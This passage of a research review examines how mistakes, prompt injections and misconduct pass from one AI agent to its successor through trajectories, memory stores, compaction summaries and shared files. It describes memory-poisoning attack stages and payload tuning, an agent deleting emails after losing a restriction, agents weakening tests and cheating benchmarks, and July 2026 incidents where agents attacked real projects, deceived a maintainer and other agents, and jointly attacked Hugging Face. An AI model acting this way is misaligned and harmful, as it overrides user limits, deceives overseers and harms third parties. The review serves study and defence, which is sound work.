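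However, a model can disagree with a text without recognizing that it didn't write it. In a separate test with ethical questions and statements about seeking power, Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8% of inserted reasoning that opposed its views, but it detected the insertions at a rate close to chance. When it objected, it treated the inserted text as its own mistake or blamed the question.

Most recent models also declined to continue the misconduct in the 500 records. GPT-5.2 avoided it in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. But most models pointed out what had gone wrong in fewer than 10% of cases, though Opus 4.5 did so in about 48%. A successor that stops the misconduct without reporting it leaves the operator unaware of the harm already done.

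Models mention tampering unprompted even less often when the conversation is ordinary. Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in each of a set of everyday conversations and gave 14 models no instruction except to continue. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of cases. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the inserted turn discussed the software LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 continued without comment, but when asked directly, it put the chance of tampering at 100%.

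Warning a model in advance makes a large difference. When a system prompt said that some of the assistant's text might not be its own, and that it should not let such text steer it, Opus 4.5's resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points and its detection by 24 to 28. The notice in *The Handoff Tax* said only that a different model had done the earlier work. But the fuller warning also made Opus 4.5 more likely to turn against earlier answers that nobody had altered, raising the rate from 1% to 12%.

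### Recognition that a model does not report

A model may react to unfamiliar text without being able to label it as unfamiliar. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for this reaction in entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. Entropy is 0.69 when a model gives two words an equal chance, and 0.06 when it gives them chances of 99% and 1%.

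G. and Lindsey had five open models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, answer the same 20 prompts, then had each model read all the answers. Every model was more certain when reading its own text than any other model's. Across the study, entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was typically three to four times lower on a model's own text.

The difference grew with model size. It was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and in a version of Llama that had been through only the first stage of training. G. and Lindsey traced part of the difference to an internal signal of surprise, which tracks how low a probability the model had assigned to the text it just read. Another model's word choices are more surprising, and surprise makes the model reading them less certain about what comes next.

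When asked directly, models could also report that somebody had inserted text, but they used a different internal mechanism, which became active only just before they answered. This fits the weak link between detection and resistance, since a model can react to foreign text while it writes without identifying it as foreign. A less certain successor may be more willing to leave its predecessor's path, or it may make more varied mistakes without being more sceptical of that path. G. and Lindsey did not test which of these happens.

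### What each mechanism predicts for a swap

| Mechanism | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Learning from examples | More bad steps do more harm, whichever model wrote them, and good steps help |
| Errors that breed errors | A successor that answers without reasoning makes extra mistakes of its own |
| An invitation to continue | The same record does less harm when the operator presents it as evidence |
| Awareness of inserted text | The successor may recognise foreign work if asked, but often follows it anyway |
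| Self-recognition | A copy of the first model continues the record more confidently than a different model does |

Learning from examples explains why, in the coding experiments, a weak model's trajectory held back a strong successor and a strong model's trajectory helped a weak one. It is also consistent with late switches doing more harm, since a longer trajectory contains more bad examples. But a longer trajectory also contains more false statements, which could cause the same harm. *AgentBaton* got better results from a log file, which is consistent with a successor being less likely to continue a record that does not look like its own work.

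The predictions conflict over whether changing models helps. If examples have the same effect whoever wrote them, a new model should follow the record about as readily as the old one. Self-recognition suggests that a different model, especially a large one, would follow it less confidently. The preference test supports the first view, because rewording by another model hardly changed resistance. But the test used short texts about everyday tastes, and a trajectory contains far more of the first model's style.

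The evidence on the successor's size is also mixed. Larger models learned faster from harmful examples, and size did not protect them from errors in the history, but they also distinguish their own text from other models' text better. An operator therefore cannot assume that a larger successor will be harder to mislead.

A third disagreement is over whether shortening the record helps. The many-shot results imply that cutting forty bad steps to four should help a great deal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, a handful of examples did more harm than a larger number, so a short summary that kept the worst episodes could do as much damage as the full history.

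Reasoning fully protected models in the adding task but only partly in the stock-trading test, where some successors reasoned at length and still left the wrong investments in place. In the adding task, a model could get each turn right without correcting earlier turns. The trading models had to undo earlier decisions, and an agent that inherits a weakened test has to do the same.

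## Can a prompt injection outlive the model it first deceived?

A prompt injection can outlive the model it first deceived if that model saves the hidden instruction in a memory store, because the text stays there when the operator replaces the model. Experiments published in 2026 found that stored instructions often steer later sessions, but the main experiments used the same model to write and read them. How often an injection would survive a real model replacement therefore has to be estimated from measurements of the separate stages.

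### From a web page to a memory note

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Suppose a coding agent looks up a software library whose web page includes an instruction for AI agents to copy error logs to an outside address. In an ordinary prompt injection, the agent sends the logs during that task, and the danger ends when the page leaves its context.

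An agent with a memory store may also save an instruction injected through a web page as a note, such as "user wants error logs copied to this address". Because the note doesn't mention the web page, it looks like the user's request, and a model that reads it a month later has little reason to question its source. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, calls this context poisoning and has separate entries for an agent's memory and for a single conversation thread, both of which a handoff can pass on.

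A stored instruction does harm only if it gets through four stages:

1. Written: a model or memory program saves the instruction.
2. Kept: the note survives, with its meaning intact, while the software merges, summarises and rewrites what it holds.
3. Retrieved: the software puts the note into the context for a later task.
4. Obeyed: the model doing that task acts on it.

Suppose the chances are 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, each assuming that the instruction got through the stage before. The chance that it affects one particular later task is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.072, or about 7%.

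The note has to be written only once, though, and it can then affect many tasks. If the last two stages repeat independently over twenty tasks, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

0.6 × 0.8 × (1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.3)²⁰) ≈ 0.46.

These figures are invented, and assuming the tasks are independent makes the second one too high, because a model that ignores a note once will probably ignore it again. If all twenty tasks turned out the same way, the chance would stay at 7%, so a realistic answer is between 7% and 46%.

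### Which stages a change of model can affect

| Stage | What decides it | Effect of replacing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Written | The model that read the page, or a separate model that manages the memory | None, if the note already exists |
| Kept | The memory software, which often uses a model to rewrite notes | Some, if the new model also does this job |
| Retrieved | A search program, or a model that picks out relevant notes | Some, if the new model searches differently or has room for more notes |
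| Obeyed | The model doing the task | Potentially large |

A somewhat more sceptical successor gives little protection against a note it reads repeatedly. In the invented example, once the note is in the store, the chance of at least one bad task in the next twenty is 96%. A successor half as likely to obey the note lowers this only to 79%. To get below 10%, the successor would have to obey the note only about once in every hundred times it read it.

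### One instruction in five memory systems

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured these stages in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging work. The researchers hid an instruction in one tool result in the first session, such as to send $10 to a particular account or recommend a particular hotel. Every later session began with a fresh context and whatever the memory system retrieved, so the instruction could affect those sessions only through memory.

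The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna in runs of 3 to 35 sessions, all in one kind of work.

| Memory system | What it keeps | Instruction stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Obeyed when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on each session | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original sessions | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% |
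| Letta | A core memory that is always shown, plus archives | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | Short facts taken from each session | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% |
| Graphiti | A network of facts | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% |

Four of the systems stored the instruction almost every time, so the difference between them came mostly from retrieval. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned only short extracted facts, which did not include the instruction.

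The last two columns also show that later tasks in Letta were not affected independently. The instruction affected 15% of them. If each task had carried that risk independently, nearly two thirds of runs of those lengths would have been affected at least once, but only 17% were. The instruction had no effect in most runs but affected tasks repeatedly in a few.

### Does the same attack work on another model?

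Yang and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Sol revise the attack's wording, or payload, for each memory system. Sol tuned the payloads against Luna on a separate set of practice tasks, and Yang and colleagues tested the revised payloads on Luna and three other models. The table shows the percentage of later tasks affected.

| Memory system | Luna, original payload | Luna, tuned | GPT-5.4 mini, tuned | DeepSeek V4 Flash, tuned | GLM 5.3 Flash, tuned |
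|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 33.9 |
| Memora | 20.4 | 29.8 | 48.7 | 38.8 | 31.7 |
| Letta | 15.3 | 46.3 | 4.9 | 35.3 | 15.1 |
| Mem0 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| Graphiti | 7.8 | 9.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

The tuned payloads also worked on models they were not written for, though usually less well than on Luna. In Memora, however, all three of the other models were more vulnerable than Luna. GPT-5.4 mini was the safest of the four in Letta and the most vulnerable in Memora, so ranking these models as successors requires knowing which memory system they would inherit.

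Most of the variation in Letta came from the last stage, where the model either obeyed the retrieved instruction or didn't. The system retrieved the tuned instruction in 82% of later tasks for GPT-5.4 mini and 72% for Luna, but GPT-5.4 mini obeyed it 6% of the time and Luna 64%.

These figures don't show what happens when one model replaces another, because Yang and colleagues changed the model that wrote the memory and the model that read it together. Each model read the original payload and stored its own version. After a swap, the new model would instead read a note that its predecessor had reworded and stored. That note might be more convincing than the original payload because it looks like established background, or it might have lost the wording that made the attack work.

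An agent that obeys a stored instruction can also create copies of it, because the memory system may record what the agent did and repeat the instruction in that record. With the tuned payload in A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that retrieved the instruction received at least one later copy of it, and 13% received only copies. Deleting the original note before the handoff would have left those copies in memory.

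### A careful model with a careless model's notes

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the writing, retrieval and use of false memories separately. They hid text in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. In 200 cases, the false memory was about how an agent should do its work. For the last two columns of the table, they put the memory in the agent's workspace and gave the agent a new task, either related or unrelated to the memory.

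| Model | Stored the false memory | Acted on it, related task | Acted on it, unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 79% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 80% | 11% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 82% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 89% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 60% | 6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks far safer than the other models in the first column. It usually declined to store the memory and often told the user why. But when the memory was already stored and the task was related to it, Sonnet acted on it 60% of the time. Most of Sonnet's protection comes when memories are written, which happens before a successor takes over.

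Their figures allow a rough estimate of what a swap would do. On related tasks, the whole attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 65% of cases and against Sonnet in 3%. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 79% of those cases. For Sonnet, a separate model that selected relevant memories retrieved it 94% of the time. If GPT-5.5 had written the memory and Sonnet had then taken over, the expected rate would be

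0.79 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.45.

Replacing GPT-5.5 with Sonnet would then cut the risk by less than a third, although Sonnet on its own was about twenty times safer. Nobody in the study tested that combination. Das and colleagues found the same kind of loss of safety benefit in some of their model swaps, but their harmful notes came from a system prompt rather than a prompt injection.

Some of the evidence in *Hidden in Memory* also comes from models reading notes that another model wrote. To get realistic notes for the second half of the experiment, Pulipaka and colleagues asked each model directly to save the false memory. When a model refused, they gave it another model's version. Sonnet refused in 43.5% of the agent cases, which means many of the notes it read came from a different model. Pulipaka and colleagues did not report those cases separately, so it isn't clear whether Sonnet relied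 on these notes more or less than on notes it had written itself.

Some products use one model to talk to the user and a second to select what to remember. Pulipaka and colleagues replayed the same conversations through five of these memory managers. Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the attacker's false memory in 24% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 64%. An operator who replaces only the assistant keeps the model that stored the false memory.

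A model that resists an injection can also leave its successor exposed. In some runs, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 identified the injection in their private reasoning but answered the user's question without mentioning it. If the operator hands over the conversation without that reasoning, the successor receives the same document without a warning.

### Does a stored instruction wear off?

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested whether harmless work would weaken a stored instruction. The tests used two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw, running on DeepSeek and Qwen models rather than Claude. The stored instruction told the agent to leak information while doing an ordinary task, for example by adding an outsider to a calendar event. The agent answered up to five rounds of harmless questions before it received that task. The table shows how often the leak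 occurred with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the only model in this part of the study.

| Task | Claude Code, at once | Claude Code, after five rounds | OpenClaw, at once | OpenClaw, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar event | 96.7% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Email | 93.3% | 86.7% | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| Shared document | 83.3% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Form | 86.7% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 66.7% |

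Huang and colleagues saw no general decay because the success rates rose and fell between rounds. But all eight rates were lower after five rounds than at the start. Several of the drops are tiny (the rates move in steps of one in thirty, so a 3.3-point drop is probably a single trial), but the instruction clearly became less effective in two of the eight cases. In most of the others, it still worked more than half the time.

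Longer histories weakened the attack more. When Yang and colleagues mixed different kinds of work in runs of up to 60 sessions, the share of tasks affected fell as more sessions passed after the injection in four of the five memory systems. In Letta, which shows its core memory every time, the share stayed at about 15% even after more than 30 sessions. When they filled the memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation before the attack, the instruction affected no later tasks in Letta and at most 5.3% in any other system, but 45% of the runs in Memora still went wrong at least once.

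The most encouraging result comes from Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They tested an agent that looks up hospital records and shares one memory among all staff. For each new question, the software retrieved the most similar earlier questions and answers as examples. The attacker was an ordinary user whose questions were meant to make the agent confuse one patient with another.

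| Model | Wrong patient's data, empty memory | Wrong patient's data, some correct memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 0% |

The improvement seems to have come at a different stage for each model. For GPT-4o mini, correct entries about the same patient crowded out the poisoned ones, and the injection rate fell from 100% to 27%. Llama accepted the poisoned entries nearly every time but followed the pattern of the correct examples instead.

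The zero comes from a narrow test, in which Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tried 50 wordings of the attack but only one pair of patients and one question. The correct memory was also small: GPT-4o mini's had six earlier entries, and only two were about the patient under attack. Since so few entries helped so much, their relevance seems to matter more than their number. The 50 conversations in *MemoryDojo* mostly competed with the instruction for retrieval, whereas the hospital entries also showed how to handle that patient correctly.

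An operator who empties the whole memory store before bringing in a successor removes the correct notes along with any poisoned ones. The hospital agent was most vulnerable when its memory was empty. A successor that can still reach the malicious source would then face it without the protection of those correct notes.

### Defences at each stage

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared defences against three kinds of attack. A direct attack puts a complete false statement into one note. A split attack spreads the statement over several notes that each look harmless. A dormant attack is an instruction that applies only in a later situation, such as preparing a monthly report. The benchmark has 1,227 cases. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched what the attacker wanted, averaged over ten models.

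| Defence | Acts when | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Prefer notes from reliable sources | Retrieving | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Check new notes for consistency | Writing | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Have a model judge each new note | Writing | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| Combination of three defences | Writing and retrieving | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

The consistency check removed about nine tenths of the direct attacks but only 56% of the split ones and 64% of the dormant ones. A program that examines one note at a time can detect little wrong when the harm depends on other notes or on a future task. Defences at retrieval worked better against split attacks because these usually need all their pieces to be retrieved together. When all the pieces got through, they changed the answer in 83.6% of cases.

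Gao and colleagues compared models but did not swap one for another in their main tests. Still, the split attack suggests a risk that a swap could create. A successor with a larger context may receive more notes at a time, including pieces that its predecessor never saw together, so an attack that had been failing for months could start to work after an upgrade. In *Hidden in Memory*, when the number of retrieved notes rose from 5 to 15, a false belief about the user turned up in 34% to 44% of unrelated conversations, compared with 3% to 6% before.

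Warnings in the system prompt help mainly when the model is writing to memory. The best warning that Pulipaka and colleagues tested cut the rate of storing false beliefs about the user from 99.8% to 1.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 95.0% to 6.2% for Kimi K2.6. Against attacks adapted to the warning, the rates rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and 64.6% for Kimi K2.6.

Huang and colleagues wrote a reminder telling the agent not to save rules from outside sources and to ask the user before disclosing anything because of a stored rule. On the calendar task in Claude Code, the reminder cut the rate at which the agent stored instructions injected through images from 65.6% to 2.2%, but the rate for plain text fell only from 96.7% to 84.4%. Once the instruction was in memory, the agent leaked information in 96.7% of cases with or without the reminder. An operator who adds a warning of this kind when changing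 models may therefore keep new injections out of memory but still have an agent that follows one already stored there.

Removing the notes works much better, provided that someone can find them. When Gao and colleagues took the planted notes out of what the model retrieved, between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers became correct. They knew which notes to remove because they had put them there. An operator would have to recognise the notes, their copies and any separate pieces. (Designs that separate data from instructions, which a later section covers, aim to stop outside text from gaining this authority in the first place.)

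### An attack is chosen to survive, and a mistake is not

These rates are a poor guide to how often a model's own mistakes outlast it. An attacker can revise a payload until models store, retrieve and obey it, and can aim it at tasks the agent is sure to perform. In *MemoryDojo*, tuning the payload raised the share of later tasks affected from 8–21% to 9–46%. Even the untuned payload was a general order written by an attacker, whereas the coding agent's note "test was faulty, fixed" is about one test, so a memory system would probably retrieve it only for related work.

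In some ways, however, a mistake is harder to keep out of a model's notes than an injection. The model that made the mistake treats it as true, so it may write it down without any resistance. A filter that looks for hidden instructions will find none. A consistency check could catch a note that contradicts the rest of the store, but not if the first model wrote the rest under the same misunderstanding. As in a split attack, several notes that are each reasonable can also combine to lead a later model to a false conclusion.

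After a swap, an attacker who still controls a web page can rewrite it to suit the successor, so the operator may have to clean the memory more than once. An ordinary mistake has no attacker adapting it to the new model. Once the operator corrects it everywhere it was recorded, it can return only if the successor makes it again.

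## What survives when context is summarised or left in shared files?

A summary usually keeps the goal of a task and the state of the work but often loses the user's restrictions on how to do the task. It can also keep a false belief but drop the evidence against it. Files, accounts and messages can last longer than a summary if an agent leaves them where others can reach them. In July 2026, an agent running on an OpenAI model took over an account that an Anthropic model had created.

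### How compaction works

A model can read only so much text at once, a limit called its context window. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Agents on long tasks often produce more text than fits, so the software around them makes room by compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual procedure:

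1. After each turn, the software compares the length of the context with a threshold, typically 90% to 95% of the window.
2. Once the context reaches the threshold, the software asks a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far.
3. The software starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. When that context fills up, the model summarises again, working from the earlier summary instead of the original conversation.

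Compaction is a kind of handoff even when the model stays the same, because the model continues with only the system prompt, the summary and whatever it looks up in the files. If the operator changes models at that point, the replacement model starts from the same material.

The coding agent that weakened a test at step 12 shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the developer had also told it at the start not to change any test without asking. At step 40, the summary might read:

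> The goal is to make all 48 tests pass, and 46 pass so far. The date test was faulty and is now fixed. The next step is to repair the two failures in the export code.

This summary keeps a misleading claim and omits the evidence against it. The full trajectory included the original test, the edit and the conflict with the specification, so a careful successor could have worked out what happened, but a successor with only the summary has no obvious reason to question the claim.

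A different summary could go wrong without containing a single false statement:

> Goal: make all 48 tests pass. 46 pass so far. Next: get the two remaining export tests to pass.

Here the developer's restriction is missing, so the successor might break it by editing the two remaining tests. A fresh start would restore the restriction, because the successor would read the developer's original message.

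### The deleted inbox

The best-known case of a lost restriction dates from February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an AI agent on the user's own computer. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent deleted emails without asking, and Yue had to run to her computer to stop it.

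Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction" and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. But she had not worked out everything that went wrong. She had tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one.

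Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, when it received a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. The summary had lost the restriction in 75 sessions, and 28 of those (37%) led to deletions. It had kept the restriction in the other 25, and only two of those (8%) did. (The 100 sessions came from 20 random seeds, each with five different messages, so they are not fully independent.)

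Repeating the restriction in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained partly because a summary can also distort the task, which repeating the restriction doesn't correct. In one session, the summary had changed "suggest what to delete" to deleting promotional and spam emails.

### How often do restrictions disappear?

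Wang and colleagues also inserted restrictions and preferences into conversations and research sessions of about 100,000 tokens. On average, only 17% survived compaction, but the results varied widely. GPT-5.4 mini kept 98% in one kind of session and 6.7% in another, and some other summarisers kept about 90% when the context was only 10,000 tokens.

Real coding sessions look much better. Salle and colleagues took 269 instructions that users had given in 44 sessions and found 81% of them in the next summary. The kind of instruction made a large difference:

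| Kind of instruction | Lost at the next compaction |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

The two studies' results differ partly because they covered different kinds of instruction. More than a third of the 269 instructions described what to build, a kind that Wang and colleagues left out because they were studying limits on a task rather than its goal. But even the instructions about how to work survived far more often than 17% of the time. The models also differed, and an instruction inserted into an unrelated conversation is probably easier to lose than one the user gave as part of the work.

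Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. It can also recover a forgotten feature by reading the half-built program. But if the user said not to touch a certain folder, the program may contain no record of that instruction.

The losses grow as a model summarises its own summaries. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no using the internet, and the implementation must be original. Although the model was explicitly asked to keep such constraints in its summaries, the first summary was missing an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

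If every compaction had the same independent chance of dropping each remaining rule, the expected number missing after *n* compactions would be

3 × (1 − (1 − 0.92 ÷ 3)ⁿ),

which gives 2.9 after ten. The actual loss was slower, probably because the models differ so much. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. The average therefore combines runs that lost nearly everything at once with runs that kept most of the rules.

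A model won't necessarily break a rule just because its summary leaves the rule out. In these runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why it started. The cheating may even have caused the omissions, since a model that is already breaking a rule has little reason to write it down.

Operators may not notice the loss, because models still perform tasks well after compaction. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. Saving the full history to a file before each compaction did not improve scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it on one benchmark.

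### Giving one model's summary to another

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested the loss of restrictions across a real change of model. Each agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. None of the seven models broke a rule while it was in context, but after compaction they broke rules in 30% of runs.

To check that the missing rule was the cause, Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and the model broke the rule in 60% of runs. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate fell to zero.

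Chen then had three models continue from one another's summaries. The table shows how often the continuing model broke the rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek continues | GLM continues | Claude continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rule in about half the runs when it was given summaries from either of the other two models. Das and colleagues found the same pattern with memory notes.

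Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the model that wrote the summary, not the one that reads it, is a little too strong. With DeepSeek's summaries, changing the reader from DeepSeek to Claude cut the violation rate from 93% to 33%. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence.

The summaries in this study were also very short. When Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, violations fell from 28% to 7%. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A successor's training can make up for a missing general safety rule, but it can't supply a company's spending limit.

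The simplest protection is to keep restrictions out of the text that the model summarises. Violations did not rise when Chen put the rule in the system prompt, which the software left intact. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any restriction to a separate list, which the software attached to the summary. The list captured more than 90% of the restrictions, and models complied with 93% to 96% of them. Neither method would catch the claim that the date test was faulty, because that claim came from the agent rather than the user.

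### Instructions left on GitHub

Even without a summary, an agent can pass on errors by leaving material where another agent will find it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, saw this happen in July 2026 while testing whether agents could break into simulated computer networks. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

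AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* describes the most serious case, which began with a false assumption. Mythos 5 searched GitHub for names from the exercise and found an unrelated public project whose name contained one of them. It then found another developer whose email address shared a term with the simulated network, and concluded that both developers were part of the test. It tried to insert malicious code into the project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

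This run lasted more than 30 hours. During the incident, an agent's aims persisted through several compactions, and the summaries may have carried incorrect assumptions forward. Without a comparison run, it is hard to know how much compaction contributed. The agent had formed its belief from coincidences it had already read and accepted, so it might have kept that belief even with the full history available.

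The agent also prepared false information for other agents. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), includes a fake bot message "left for the next AI agent to read". The message claimed that one of the proposed code changes had been approved and was waiting to be merged. It resembles the coding agent's note "test was faulty, fixed", except that the fake bot message was written to deceive.

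In another part of the incident, an agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Chaos Labs reports that what it left included a GitHub access token, which GPT-5.6 Sol recovered in a separate run. Sol used the inherited account, then set up a malicious server on its test machine.

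AISI ran Mythos 5 and Sol separately, without replacing one with the other, and Sol's context contained nothing from Mythos 5 until Sol found the token online. That matters more to this report's question than the number of actions, because a fresh start removes the first model's influence only if the second model can't reach what the first left elsewhere.

It is less clear how much the inherited account changed Sol's behaviour. Sol's only recorded misconduct occurred in one of its 35 runs, apparently the one in which it found the token, which suggests that the token played a part. But there was another trigger, a mistake in the prompt that in several runs led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without going outside its limits. AISI doubts that this mistake fully explains the misconduct, because some agents with the correct instructions also misbehaved.

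### The message board in the Hugging Face attack

A larger exchange between agents took place earlier that month. On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known software weakness and capture a secret string called a flag. The agents ran on models including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

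*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed, based on an investigation for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Some agents noticed traces of others in an internal store of software packages, and one of them set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

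Newcomers took over work that others had begun. About ten hours after one agent started the board, a second agent with the same task found it, and the founder gave the second agent a dossier of research on how to cheat. The second agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. Later, one agent posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found online, and then discovered a way to make the company's servers leak data. After another agent reproduced the method and shared it, hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in.

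The board also spread the false belief that the scoring system would read the agents' transcripts and reject flags generated without solving the tasks. The agents had found a way to generate flags like this, and much of the board's work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to understand or get round the nonexistent check. The dossier repeated the mistake, although agents could also have reached it independently by reading the ExploitGym paper.

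Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it, though many realised that it was unethical and outside their task. This figure doesn't measure how often misconduct passes from one agent to another. The agents most likely to find the board had received impossible tasks by accident and were already looking for ways to cheat. They also shared any tendencies their models had from training. Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that used the board, so there is no comparison group of similar agents that never found it.

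The board gave agents abilities they lacked alone. Wijk and colleagues judge that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the milestones without help. The activity also depended on agents that were still running. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had ended, including those of every identified central coordinator, and the attack had produced little of use. Work on the attack then fell sharply, even though new agents could still read the old messages.

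### Which routes have researchers tested?

Material can reach a successor by at least six routes. The table gives the best evidence for each.

| Route | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Full trajectory | *The Handoff Tax* tested mistakes and Menon and colleagues tested misconduct, both with a change of model |
| Compaction summary | *The Handoff Tax* tested mistakes and Chen tested lost restrictions, both with a change of model |
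| Memory store | Das and colleagues tested harmful goals with a change of model; most work on prompt injection used one model throughout |
| Shared files and code | Li and colleagues tested mistakes with a change of model; for misconduct, the AISI incident has no comparison group |
| Messages between agents | *Mind Viruses* tested how goals spread; the Hugging Face attack has no comparison group |
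| Web content | Many experiments test prompt injection, but few change the model afterwards |

Operators use most of the best-tested routes on purpose. In the two incidents of July 2026, however, the agents found one another's material through shared files, public pages and messages, and the evidence on misconduct is weakest for those routes.

### Can harmless-looking text carry a trait?

In all of these routes, a careful reader could check what the text means. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a trait can also pass through text that seems unrelated to it. They gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on the lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them.

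The second model picked up the preference when it was trained on the lists, but not when it only had them in its context. The effect also did not appear when the two models had different base models. An ordinary handoff does not train the successor and often involves a different base model, so the experiment gives little reason to expect hidden traits to pass through a handed-over file.

Context alone may sometimes carry a bias. In work on "subliminal prompting", researchers have shifted a model's preferences with seemingly unrelated text in a prompt, and the resulting bias can spread through a group of agents. They planted the bias deliberately, which differs from the original model accidentally passing on a trait in its working notes.

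## How far back must the successor restart?

The successor must restart from a point before the first model's error, and all the state it gets back, such as files, notes and messages, must be consistent. Consistency doesn't show that the restart point is early enough, because the first model may have built all of that state on the same mistake.

A recovery block, described earlier, returns one program to a checkpoint saved just before it ran. Agents are harder to roll back because they exchange messages with other programs and may work for hours before anyone notices a problem.

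### When saved states fit together

Suppose a coding agent sends a finished file to a reviewing agent, which approves it. If the coder then returns to a checkpoint from before it wrote the file but the reviewer keeps its current state, the reviewer has approved a file that no longer exists.

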